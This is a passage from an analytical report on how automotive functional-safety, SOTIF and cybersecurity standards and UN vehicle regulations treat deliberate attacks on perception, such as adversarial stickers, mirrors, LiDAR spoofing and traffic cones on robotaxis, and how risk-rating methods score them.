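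The ASIL determines which of the standard's requirements apply. At ASIL D, for example, the usual target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. The analysis also produces safety goals, such as "the vehicle must brake for obstacles in its lane", and a functional safety concept. The concept might require the vehicle to detect a failed LiDAR and slow down. Later stages add the tests and calculations that show the hardware and software can do this.

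Very little of that evidence applies to attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites research that deliberately injected faults into lockstep microcontrollers certified to ASIL D and disrupted them. A lockstep chip runs the same program on two processors and compares the results, which is a good way to catch random errors. Breier and Hou conclude that safety mechanisms do not by themselves provide resistance to attack.

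### Performance insufficiencies: ISO 21448

According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and covers only deviations from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or from performance insufficiencies. It applies to emergency braking and to automation at Levels 1 to 5.

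The key concept is the triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The weakness is the inaccurate classifier, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle at that moment.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers specify the function, identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. They then search for conditions that trigger the hazards and either improve the design or restrict where the system may operate. They test known hazardous scenarios on a track or in simulation, and rely more on long drives and varied simulations to find unknown ones. After release, they keep watching for new triggers.

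A manufacturer can exclude fog from the operational design domain, but the vehicle then has to detect fog. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that any definition of safety has to include enforcing the domain's limits, because human judgment is no longer there to enforce them. A manufacturer can't exclude attackers in a comparable way, because the vehicle can't reliably detect them.

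An acceptance criterion can be a statistical limit on risk, which ISO suggests deriving from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometers. Suppose the criterion is one crash into a stopped car per 10 million kilometers. If a test fleet has no such crash in 30 million kilometers, its true rate is below the criterion with about 95% confidence, provided that the test driving resembles ordinary driving. If nobody attacked the fleet during the test, the result provides no evidence about how it would perform under attack.

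The required outputs are acceptance criteria, an analysis of weaknesses and triggers, a test strategy, an evaluation of the remaining risk from known and unknown scenarios, a recommendation on release and a process for monitoring vehicles in use.

The scope clause of ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, "cybersecurity threats", and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. An earlier draft, quoted by GlobalSpec, gives an example of this abuse in which a substitute hand fools the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Molloy and McDermid describe a real case in which a Peugeot left a motorway while its driver sat in the back seat and boasted that a water bottle was driving. ISO 21448 does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as using a highway feature in a city, but its definition of misuse excludes any use of the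 system intended to cause harm.

A table in the introduction shows which standards cover each cause of hazards. ISO 21448 and several other standards cover "impact from vehicle surroundings", which includes weather, other road users and roadside infrastructure. Only ISO/SAE 21434 covers an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities".

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 also overlap. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside the camera, which is both a hardware fault and an environmental problem. A sensor that drifts out of calibration with age could belong under either standard. ISO itself says that one could interpret performance insufficiencies as systematic faults. This overlap does little harm, because both standards are meant to reduce accidental risks and a team that picks the "wrong" one still has to deal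 with the problem. Misclassifying an attack can do more harm, because two of the three standards don't cover attacks.

### Attacks: ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, "including their components and interfaces", from the first concept to the scrapyard. Its central method is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Breier and Hou describe its activities, which look like this for a sticker on the stopped car:

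1. Identify the assets, the things of value that an attack could compromise, and the damage that would follow. Here the asset is the list of detected objects, the property to protect is its integrity, and the damage is a crash.
2. Describe the threat scenario. Someone puts a sticker on the car that makes the camera network see an empty road.
3. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating borrows the severity scale of ISO 26262, so a probable death is severe.
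4. Work out the attack paths. One path is to obtain a similar network, design a pattern against it, print the pattern and stick it on.
5. Rate the attack feasibility of each path from very low to high. "High" means that the attack takes little effort.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide how to treat the risk. The manufacturer can avoid it by dropping the feature, reduce it, share it with another party, or retain it.

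The standard leaves the exact combination in step 6 to the manufacturer but includes an example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The manufacturer must document the analysis, set cybersecurity goals for the risks it decides to reduce, and turn those goals into requirements that it implements and verifies. It validates the result at vehicle level and keeps looking for new vulnerabilities until support for the vehicle ends. UN Regulation No. 155, an approval rule covered in the next section, makes a similar risk assessment compulsory in many countries.

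ISO/SAE 21434 does not list attacks that a vehicle must withstand, and its scope clause rules out prescribing "specific technology or solutions". Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, a briefing on two companion documents, calls the standard's requirements on verification and validation "very high-level". A manufacturer could apparently comply by rating the sticker as a small risk, retaining that risk and recording its reasons. How much evidence on perception attacks the standard requires therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer's own analysts rate those attacks.

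### The stopped car in a joint analysis

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) puts HARA and TARA side by side in one workflow for camera perception in vehicles at Level 3 and above. Both analyses use the same item definition. HARA then identifies and rates hazards, leading to safety goals, while TARA identifies and rates threats, leading to risk treatment. The paper applies the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks, including lack of robustness to small changes in the input.

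One of their threat scenarios is nearly the same as the stopped-car case. A sticker on a vehicle makes the network interpret the vehicle as empty road, so the system does not detect the danger of a collision. They rate the impact as high (a potential crash), the feasibility as medium (the attacker has to be physically close) and the risk as high. The treatment is to reduce the risk through "physical robustness" and adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the network's training data. Their scale has fewer steps than the standard's, but severe impact and medium feasibility would give a risk value of 4 in the example matrix.

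In the HARA, the hazard is that a crafted input causes a misclassification and then a crash or a missed detection. Controllability is C3 because there is no driver to fall back on at Level 4 and above. The safety goal is robustness against manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. Both analyses therefore give the perception team much the same requirement, which is a good reason to do them together.

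However, the HARA entry does not fit easily within the scope of ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A network that misreads a sticker is behaving as its training led it to and has not malfunctioned. On a strict reading, the case belongs under ISO 21448, which the workflow does not include.

The ratings are also the researchers' own judgment, as they acknowledge, rather than the result of incident data or a panel of experts. Their only stated reason for "medium" is physical proximity. They do not consider whether the sticker would work on the car, although most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed. Rahim, Ali and Barabady (2025), in *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, rate adversarial attacks on camera inputs as high in likelihood and critical in impact, and call for immediate action. They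 base this on published research and past reports. The worked rating illustrates the method but is weak evidence of the size of the risk.

### Mirrors, stickers and a traffic cone

In the mirror experiment from the previous section, reflected sunlight made a classifier misread a speed sign. Whether ISO 21448 covers such a reflection seems to depend on why the mirror is there. If someone moving house leaves a mirror against a fence and the sun happens to produce the same effect, the mirror is part of the vehicle's surroundings and therefore a triggering condition under the standard. If someone puts the same mirror there to cause a crash, it is presumably a cybersecurity threat, which the standard excludes, even though the light entering the camera is identical.

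Evidence that a car copes with stray mirrors only partly shows that it can withstand an attacker who places one deliberately. If engineers show that no mirror position causes a perception error, they have covered both cases. But suppose that one position in 10,000 does. A SOTIF team could reasonably accept that risk, because stray mirrors are rare and one would have to stand in exactly that position. An attacker who has found the position can put a mirror there.

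Stickers on signs are harder to classify because there are more possible motives. A band's sticker that happens to confuse a sign-recognition system falls under ISO 21448, while a pattern optimized to fool the network is an attack. A vandal who covers half a sign means to damage it but may not be thinking of automated vehicles. ISO 21448 seems the better fit for this case because vandalism is a foreseeable part of the surroundings. An investigator who finds the sign after a crash may not be able to tell which of the three cases applies.

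In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The cones were real, so the perception system made no mistake. No part had failed, and nobody had fed the vehicles false data. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse by "other road participants", and this misuse is now foreseeable. But the standard excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the system's intended use, and placing the cones was deliberate. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a blocked taxi would count as operational damage, but it is hard to call the cone an exploit when the vehicle did what its designers specified. The most natural reading is probably that the specification had a gap, because nobody had decided how the taxi should resume driving. That would put the case back under ISO 21448, unless the act is counted as feature abuse.

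### SOTIF trigger or cyberattack?

Researchers disagree about whether deceptive objects are a cybersecurity matter or a SOTIF matter. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, observe that adversarial examples are usually treated as cybersecurity, but argue that deceptive signs and obstacles belong under SOTIF because they are part of the operating environment. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) also applies SOTIF to attacks, using its improvement cycle to determine which parts of a system fail and which stay safe when an attacker compromises some of the sensors. It gives two reasons for this choice: SOTIF already deals with the limits of sensors, and ISO/SAE 21434 leaves specific attacks out of scope.

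There are good practical reasons for this view. A vehicle detects only light and echoes, so it can't detect intent. The likely remedies are more varied training data, a different type of sensor, or slowing down when the sensors disagree, and the perception engineers responsible for these already work under ISO 21448. ISO also lists a "lack of robustness" to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazardous behavior that the standard addresses.

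One objection to applying ISO 21448 (SOTIF) to attacks is that the standard explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, does not discuss security because it interprets SOTIF as excluding "antagonistic attacks". That was a fair reading of the draft standard at the time, but it means the safety case contains no evidence on attacks. A second objection is that SOTIF criteria can rest on accident rates, which an attacker can change at will.

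The argument for applying ISO/SAE 21434 is that attackers, unlike fog, adapt to countermeasures. If a manufacturer trains its network to recognize one kind of sticker, someone can design another. In a TARA, the manufacturer assesses who the attackers are, what they know and what access they have. The standard also requires manufacturers to keep up with new vulnerabilities for as long as they support the vehicle. Pavlitska and colleagues show that the standard's terms fit these attacks too. If the list of detected objects is an asset whose integrity is worth protecting, a sticker compromises that integrity without anyone breaking into a computer.

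The standard covers the vehicle's own electronics, but its scope includes interfaces, and a camera is an interface with the outside world. The sticker being on someone else's car is therefore a fairly weak reason to exclude the attack. A more serious problem is that security engineers rely on keys, authentication and patches, and encryption cannot block a sticker. The standard also does not specify how many approaches, distances and lighting conditions a convincing test would need, a question SOTIF engineers have much more practice with.

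As the standards are worded, a deliberate attack belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. The exclusion in ISO 21448 limits what that standard covers, but does not stop a SOTIF team from testing deceptive objects. It would be sensible for the security team to use the TARA to decide which attackers and attacks to consider, and for the perception team to measure how the vehicle copes. Otherwise, each team may assume that the other is dealing with the sticker. The University of York supports this kind of exchange in its guidance on PAS 11281, a British code of practice on how security affects safety. The university warns that security concerns can change which systems affect safety and whether the designers' safety assumptions still hold. It also expects the industry to find the code challenging.

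### Exposure and attackers

Exposure in a HARA rates the driving situation, but people easily mistake it for the frequency of the cause. The situation here is highway driving, which is E4 whatever makes the vehicle miss the car, so with S3 and C3 the result should be ASIL D. An analyst who instead asks how often drivers encounter deceptive stickers will find hardly any records and may choose E1. The ratings then add up to 7, or ASIL A, for a crash that could be fatal and that nobody can prevent.

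Even correct exposure ratings can understate the risk when there is an attacker. For example, if vehicles spend less than 1% of their time approaching a stopped car just beyond the crest of a hill on a wet road, the rating is E2 and the total drops to 8, or ASIL B. That reduction is reasonable for a sensor that fails at random, because fewer than one in 100 such failures will happen there, but not for an attack, because the attacker can choose the hill and wait for rain.

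A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) avoids this problem because it rates how easy an attack is instead of how often the situation occurs. But an easy attack can still be rare, and the feasibility rating doesn't account for how many people would want to carry it out.

### Attacks that need someone to be there

The other rating problem is in the feasibility step of the TARA. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for this step, but Annex G gives three examples. Breier and Hou examined how all three treat attacks that need physical access.

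The attack-vector method rates an attack only by how the attacker reaches the target. It rates a network attack high, an adjacent-network attack medium, a local attack low and a physical attack very low. Breier and Hou confirm that it rates any path that needs physical access very low, regardless of the asset, the attacker or the design.

The second method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws. Exploitability is *E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*, where the factors stand for the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20, so *E* reaches only 0.91 even if the attack is as easy as possible in every other respect. Any score up to 1.05 rates very low, so this method also caps physical attacks at that rating.

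Breier and Hou were writing about attacks on a vehicle's control units, in which someone connects equipment to a chip. Their result applies to stickers and lasers only if an analyst classes those attacks as "physical". CVSS uses that word only for attacks that require the attacker to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, and someone aiming a laser from the roadside does neither. One analyst might still call the attack physical because somebody has to be there, while another might compare it to a Bluetooth attack from nearby and choose "adjacent". The categories suit computer interfaces, and none of them really fits an optical attack. The attack-vector method therefore undervalues optical attacks if the analyst classes them as physical, but the standard does not require that classification or this method.

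The third method, attack potential, adds up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table compares the methods for the sticker on the stopped car, using illustrative ratings rather than measurements. The attack potential rating assumes an expert who uses public information and ordinary equipment and has easy access to the car. In the last row, a layman copies a published design within a day.

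| Method | Points | Feasibility | Risk value if impact is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector or CVSS, "physical" | – | Very low | 2 |
| Attack vector, "adjacent" | – | Medium | 4 |
| Attack potential, design takes up to six months | 24 | Low | 3 |
| Attack potential, design takes up to one month | 11 | High | 5 |
| Attack potential, published design | 1 | High | 5 |

The same sticker can get any risk value from 2 to 5. Attack potential reflects what the attacker has to do better than the other two methods, but it is very sensitive to the time estimate. An elapsed time of up to six months scores 17 points and one of up to one month scores only 4, so changing the estimate from six months to one moves the rating from low straight to high. Breier and Hou found the same instability for control units. One type of electromagnetic pulse attack received all four ratings, depending on who the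 attacker was and whether somebody had already published the method.

The cap gives its most absurd rating to the traffic cone attack. A layman can carry out the attack in a few seconds, and it gets 1 point under the attack-potential method. That means high feasibility, but the attack-vector method rates it very low because someone has to put the cone on the taxi by hand.

Publication makes perception attacks much easier to repeat, because anyone can print a pattern once it is online. Breier and Hou point out that smart card evaluators rate the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it, a distinction that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make. An analyst rating a sticker attack would also have to consider whether a design that works on one car works on another.

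Annex E of the standard describes cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thorough the engineering work should be. In its example, the level depends on the impact and the attack vector. Breier and Hou report that a physical vector gets level 1 of 4 for moderate or major impact and level 2 for severe impact, the lowest level for each impact. An attack that the method underrates may therefore also receive less scrutiny, so the mistake is less likely to be discovered.

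Breier and Hou propose that analysts give a design no credit for resisting a hardware attack until they have evidence that it does. The same rule would suit perception. An analyst would assume that a sticker can fool the vehicle's perception system until a competent tester has tried and failed to make one that does.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

All three standards are under revision, but the published plans leave the division between them as it is.

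A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a 12-week ballot on the draft of that part opened on October 14, 2026. The draft's scope still excludes nominal performance. The ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware, opened the same day. According to *Road vehicles* from DIN, the German standards institute, Part 3, which contains the HARA, is to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

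The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO's project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists it as newly registered. The scope text on that page still excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, though ISO could change it during drafting.

In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the working group, reported in December that the group had decided on "no change in scope or structure". The group plans more guidance on conducting a TARA in different situations, with at least two examples so that nobody treats a single one as a blueprint. An example about a camera or LiDAR would help a great deal, but the roadmap does not mention one.

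Two companion documents will probably be published first. One, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, expands on the assurance levels and adds "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a design should reach once its defenses are in place. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft that cuts the levels from four to three (basic, intermediate and advanced) and keeps targeted attack feasibility in a purely informative annex. Wooderson's briefing shows that the assurance level would still depend on the attack vector, so the problem with physical attacks could carry over. Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still lists a draft dated July 2026.

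The other document, ISO/SAE TR 8477, covers verification and validation, where the current requirements are thinnest. As a technical report, it will contain guidance but no requirements. Krzeszewski's roadmap would merge it into the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434, which could give some of its contents more force. Development of that edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so manufacturers will probably be working with the 2021 edition until 2029 or later.

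## What vehicle approval rules require on sensor attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but a manufacturer that wants to sell a new car model in Europe or Japan needs cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rule. According to a law firm's briefing, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulations are binding in the jurisdictions that apply them, and those jurisdictions recognize each other's approvals. The United States and China are outside this system.

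Regulation No. 155 does not contain the words "camera" or "LiDAR", so whether it covers attacks that use a deceptive sticker or a false laser pulse depends on a definition, an annex and a catch-all phrase.

### What the manufacturer does and the authority checks

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), an approval authority first certifies the manufacturer's cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type.

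For each vehicle type, paragraph 7.3.3 requires an "exhaustive risk assessment", which in practice is a TARA. The manufacturer must consider the vehicle's individual elements, their interactions with each other and with external systems, every threat in Annex 5, and "any other relevant risk". Paragraph 7.3.4 then requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the identified risks with proportionate mitigations. ISO/SAE 21434 is more lenient because it lets a manufacturer retain a risk and record its reasons. But the word "proportionate" in paragraph 7.3.4 probably allows a manufacturer to do very little about a risk it has rated as small.

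Paragraph 7.3.6 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval to verify that the security measures are effective. It does not set a number of trials, a level of attacker skill or a pass mark. If a manufacturer tested its defense against stickers with only one printed pattern, at one distance and in one lighting condition, the authority would have to judge whether that was sufficient.

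Under paragraph 5.1.1, the authority first checks documents to confirm that the manufacturer has managed supplier risks, documented its risk assessment and test results, built in security measures, and provided ways to detect attacks and log data about them. Under paragraph 5.1.2, it also tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, to verify that the vehicle has the documented measures. It tests only a sample, focusing on risks "assessed as high during the risk assessment".

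The manufacturer's ratings therefore influence what the authority tests. The sticker from the previous section, whose risk value could be anything from 2 to 5, would probably be included in the sample at 5 and left out at 2. Even if the authority picks the sticker, it only has to verify the documented measures. If the documented measure is a comparison between camera and LiDAR detections, the authority can confirm that the vehicle makes the comparison. It may also hire someone to design an object that defeats the comparison, but the regulation does not require this.

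After approval, paragraph 7.4.1 requires the manufacturer to report at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and to confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority can demand a remedy and ultimately withdraw the certificate. The reporting requirement could be the most useful provision for perception, because published attacks improve quickly. For example, a manufacturer that had relied on LiDAR pulse marking would have had to report that Sato and colleagues had found a way around it, provided that LiDAR spoofing counts as a cyber-attack.

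### Sensors in Annex 5

Annex 5 lists threats in Part A and matches them with mitigations in Parts B and C. If a manufacturer fails to consider a threat in Part A, the authority must refuse approval. Sensors come up under three items:

| Item | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems that have remote access |
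| 20.3 | Tampering with monitoring systems, for example by blocking messages | Access control, plus a remark that comparing data sources could help |
| 32.1 | Physical manipulation, including replacing a sensor or falsifying what it measures | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access |

Item 16.3 may not cover LiDAR spoofing, although it seems to when read on its own, since spoofing is interference with a sensor. The item belongs to a group of threats about external connectivity, alongside remote keys and telematics. "Short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems, in which case the item covers sensors that report by radio, such as those for tire pressure. The matching mitigation also supports this narrower reading, because security controls on remote access can stop someone from logging in but cannot keep laser light out of a receiver.

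Item 32.1 gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a Hall effect sensor connected to the gearbox. The sensor measures a magnetic field, from which the vehicle can work out how fast a shaft is turning. The magnet changes the field, so the sensor gives a false reading even though it works as built and nobody has touched the software. A sticker affects a camera-based detector in much the same way, by changing the scene that the camera records.

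The magnet has to be close to the gearbox, so measures against unauthorized access can help, but no carmaker can control access to the back of a stranger's broken-down car. Part B also omits the magnet example. Its entry for 32.1 mentions only manipulation of the manufacturer's hardware, such as adding an unauthorized device.

The remark under item 20.3 comes closest to describing a defense for perception. According to the remark, "correlating the data from different sources of information" could mitigate data manipulation attacks on sensors. Sensor fusion does this when it compares a camera's detections with a LiDAR's. But the surrounding items concern falsified mileage, speed and diagnostic records, and the remark uses "could", while most of the annex's mitigations use "shall".

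If a listed mitigation is irrelevant to a threat or insufficient against it, paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to use another appropriate one. If the regulation covers deceptive objects, access control alone is not an adequate mitigation for them.

### Is a sticker a cyber threat?

Paragraph 2.2 defines cyber security as the protection of road vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". UNECE defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, but does not define "cyber threat" or "cyber-attack".

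On a narrow reading, the regulation does not cover deceptive objects. A sticker on a stopped car does not affect any electronic component of the approaching vehicle. That vehicle's camera accurately captures a real object, and the network then misinterprets the image. Annex 5 mostly covers messages, software, keys and access, and its mitigations are ordinary computer security measures. The phrase "any other relevant risk" does little to widen the scope on this reading, because a risk presumably has to concern cybersecurity to be relevant to the regulation.

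On a broad reading, the same phrase covers deceptive objects. The definition protects the vehicle's functions as well as its parts, and detecting a stopped car is a function. A vulnerability is any weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, which includes a neural network that a sticker can fool. Annex 5 lists false satellite-navigation signals, so an attack can come entirely from outside the vehicle, and it also lists the magnet. A footnote gives the forerunner of ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that an authority's staff should have.

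The broad reading fits the text better, mainly because of the magnet. If falsifying a magnetic field counts as an attack on a gearbox sensor, falsifying laser echoes should presumably count as an attack on a LiDAR. The case for including stickers is weaker because they make the software misinterpret a correct camera measurement. A manufacturer could reasonably argue for leaving stickers out of its assessment, but it would be taking a risk.

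The reading also affects what the vehicle records. Paragraph 7.3.7 requires forensic data for analyzing attempted or successful cyber-attacks. If cyber-attacks include those made with stickers and lasers, an investigator will need camera images and point clouds from the moments before a crash. On the narrow reading, records of network traffic and software changes might be enough.

The regulation has a procedure for settling such disagreements. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must upload its assessment methods and minimum performance levels to a secure UN database. Other authorities can comment within 14 days, and if they cannot agree, a UN working party decides on a common interpretation. An authority may already have told the others how it treats deceptive objects, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

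The public drafting work has addressed other issues. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists proposals from spring 2026 on vehicles that several companies build in stages, equipment with negligible cyber risk, and whether the same authority must issue both approvals. A British proposal would amend the Annex 5 tables to cover hackers breaking into a robotaxi operator's systems and sending commands to its vehicles. None would resolve the status of a sticker, but the British proposal shows that a country can ask for additions to the annex, and a short entry on false light, laser pulses and deceptive objects would settle the question.

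### Regulation No. 185 and the global technical regulation

The new rules for automated driving may matter more for deceptive objects than the cybersecurity regulation does. The UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above and share a technical foundation.

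Regulation No. 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. A treaty notice dated July 30, 2026 gave them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not write the text into its own regulations.

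The requirements mostly concern outcomes. The draft global regulation that Sidley quotes includes the rule that the system's driving behavior "shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving. There are no quantitative performance requirements, and manufacturers can use any technology. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle and licensing authorities, welcomed the decision to regulate outcomes without specifying sensor configurations.

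Outcome requirements avoid much of the argument about what counts as "cyber". A vehicle that hits a stopped car has failed to respond to a relevant object, whether the cause was low sun or a sticker. The manufacturer could still argue that the attacker caused the collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that the collision rule is too absolute. It wants the rule to allow for obscured sensors and unpredictable road users, and would prefer a test of unreasonable risk. That test would again require an estimate of how likely an attack is, which nobody can make well.

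The general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Taken literally, it would require a vehicle to cope with almost every adversarial input that exploits a difference between human and machine perception. For example, false laser pulses that hide a pedestrian from LiDAR would not hide the pedestrian from a human driver, who also would not brake for a poster that looks like plain road surface.

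However, nobody has worked out how to measure this. The American consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation want different things from regulators, but both object that the benchmark lacks objective criteria. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist".

### Degraded sensors and cybersecurity in the new rules

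The draft guidance has the clearest wording on degraded sensors. One requirement refers to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" without explaining how they differ. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed explanation that would treat the three words as a single category covering any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain. The category would include warnings from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would perceive without a warning, and faults in the automated driving system itself.

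A LiDAR that an attacker has flooded with pulses fits this description, because the vehicle has lost some of its capability. The system would then have to respond as it would to a broken sensor. This helps against attacks that blind a sensor, which the vehicle can often detect. It helps less against an attack that hides one pedestrian and leaves the rest of the scene intact, because the system has no sign that anything is wrong. The three kinds of problem in the explanation are also all problems with the vehicle rather than outside interference.

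Inside Global Tech reports only that systems must incorporate cybersecurity and software update capabilities. The United Kingdom had submitted draft provisions on both subjects in October 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), and the UN's cybersecurity task force reviewed the requirements in April 2026. Such a general duty would not settle whether manufacturers must address a sticker that deceives a camera, because they would still have to decide whether that is a cybersecurity matter.

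The safety case may be a better route to covering sensor attacks. Regulators will audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have published an attack that hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h, so a similar attack is foreseeable in the ordinary sense of the word. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that the draft gives no guidance on how many scenarios are enough or how to quantify foreseeability. A manufacturer could also follow ISO 21448 and leave deliberate attacks to its security team.

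An authority could run its own attack test. The global regulation allows confirmatory tests "at the option of the Contracting Party", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes, and does not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance wants clear limits on these tests and no duplication of the manufacturer's own. For attack resilience, the current vagueness is useful because it lets a skeptical authority put a deceptive object on the test track. Authorities could lose that freedom if regulators later agree on a fixed list of scenarios that includes no attacks.

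Monitoring after sale would catch only some attacks. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the thresholds for reporting serious occurrences include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. A false obstacle that stops a robotaxi in traffic for ten minutes would probably meet neither threshold. It might appear in the periodic reports if the manufacturer recognizes a pattern. Vehicles must also store data for investigators, but the data will show an attack only if it includes enough of the sensor recordings.

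The guidance may answer some of these questions, but not before the regulation takes effect. The working party plans to submit it for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Work on a second phase of the rules has already begun. In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements without matching assessment provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor who finds a requirement that seems to cover sensor attacks should therefore check whether it has a matching assessment provision.

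Japan has raised a harder problem for the second phase: "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. These systems might not produce a list of detected objects, which an attack test needs to count missed pedestrians. Without that list, the tester would have to measure whether the vehicle brakes instead.

### How the other rules compare

The table sets the UN texts beside the main rules in the EU, the United States and China.

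| Rule | Binding? | What it contains on sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 (cybersecurity) | Yes, where countries apply it | Risk assessment, and tests that the manufacturer chooses |
| UN Regulation No. 156 (software updates) | Yes, where countries apply it | Control of updates, with no perception test |
| UN Regulation No. 157 (automated lane keeping) | Yes, where countries apply it | Detection tests with ordinary targets |
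| UN Regulation No. 185 (automated driving) | From late January 2027, barring objections | Safety case, audits and monitoring |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Only if a country adopts it | Much the same as No. 185 |
| EU AI Act | Not directly, for vehicles | A clause on adversarial examples |
| NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance | No | Names LiDAR spoofing and camera blinding |
| China's GB 44495 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Yes | Tests of connections, communications, updates and data |
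| China's GB 44721 (automated driving) | From July 2027 | Follows the draft UN text, with more detail |

None of the UN, EU or US rules appears to prescribe a perception attack test, meaning one that specifies the attack, the procedure and the pass criterion.

UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest to testing perception itself. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. The regulation's introduction, in a copy on the industry site MarkLines, describes a system that performs the driving task instead of the driver and has to manage all situations, including failures. Inside Global Tech therefore seems to be mistaken in grouping the regulation with driver assistance.

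A manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and the distance must be at least 46 meters for a system limited to 60 km/h. Testers check the declared field of view with targets such as a motorcycle and a pedestrian. The manufacturer must also show how the system copes with conditions that shorten its range, for example by slowing down, and that wear and aging will not reduce the range below the minimum. Regulation No. 185 would be stronger with similar numerical requirements for degraded sensing.

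However, the targets in those tests are meant to be detectable. A test with a pedestrian dummy in ordinary clothes at 46 meters provides evidence about detection range, but hardly any about whether the system would detect a pedestrian whom someone is trying to hide. For attacks, Regulation No. 157 refers manufacturers to Regulation No. 155, so the problem of the two readings applies here too. Regulation No. 157 does include the useful principle that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event, even when no part has failed. A successful attack on one sensor is arguably such a malfunction.

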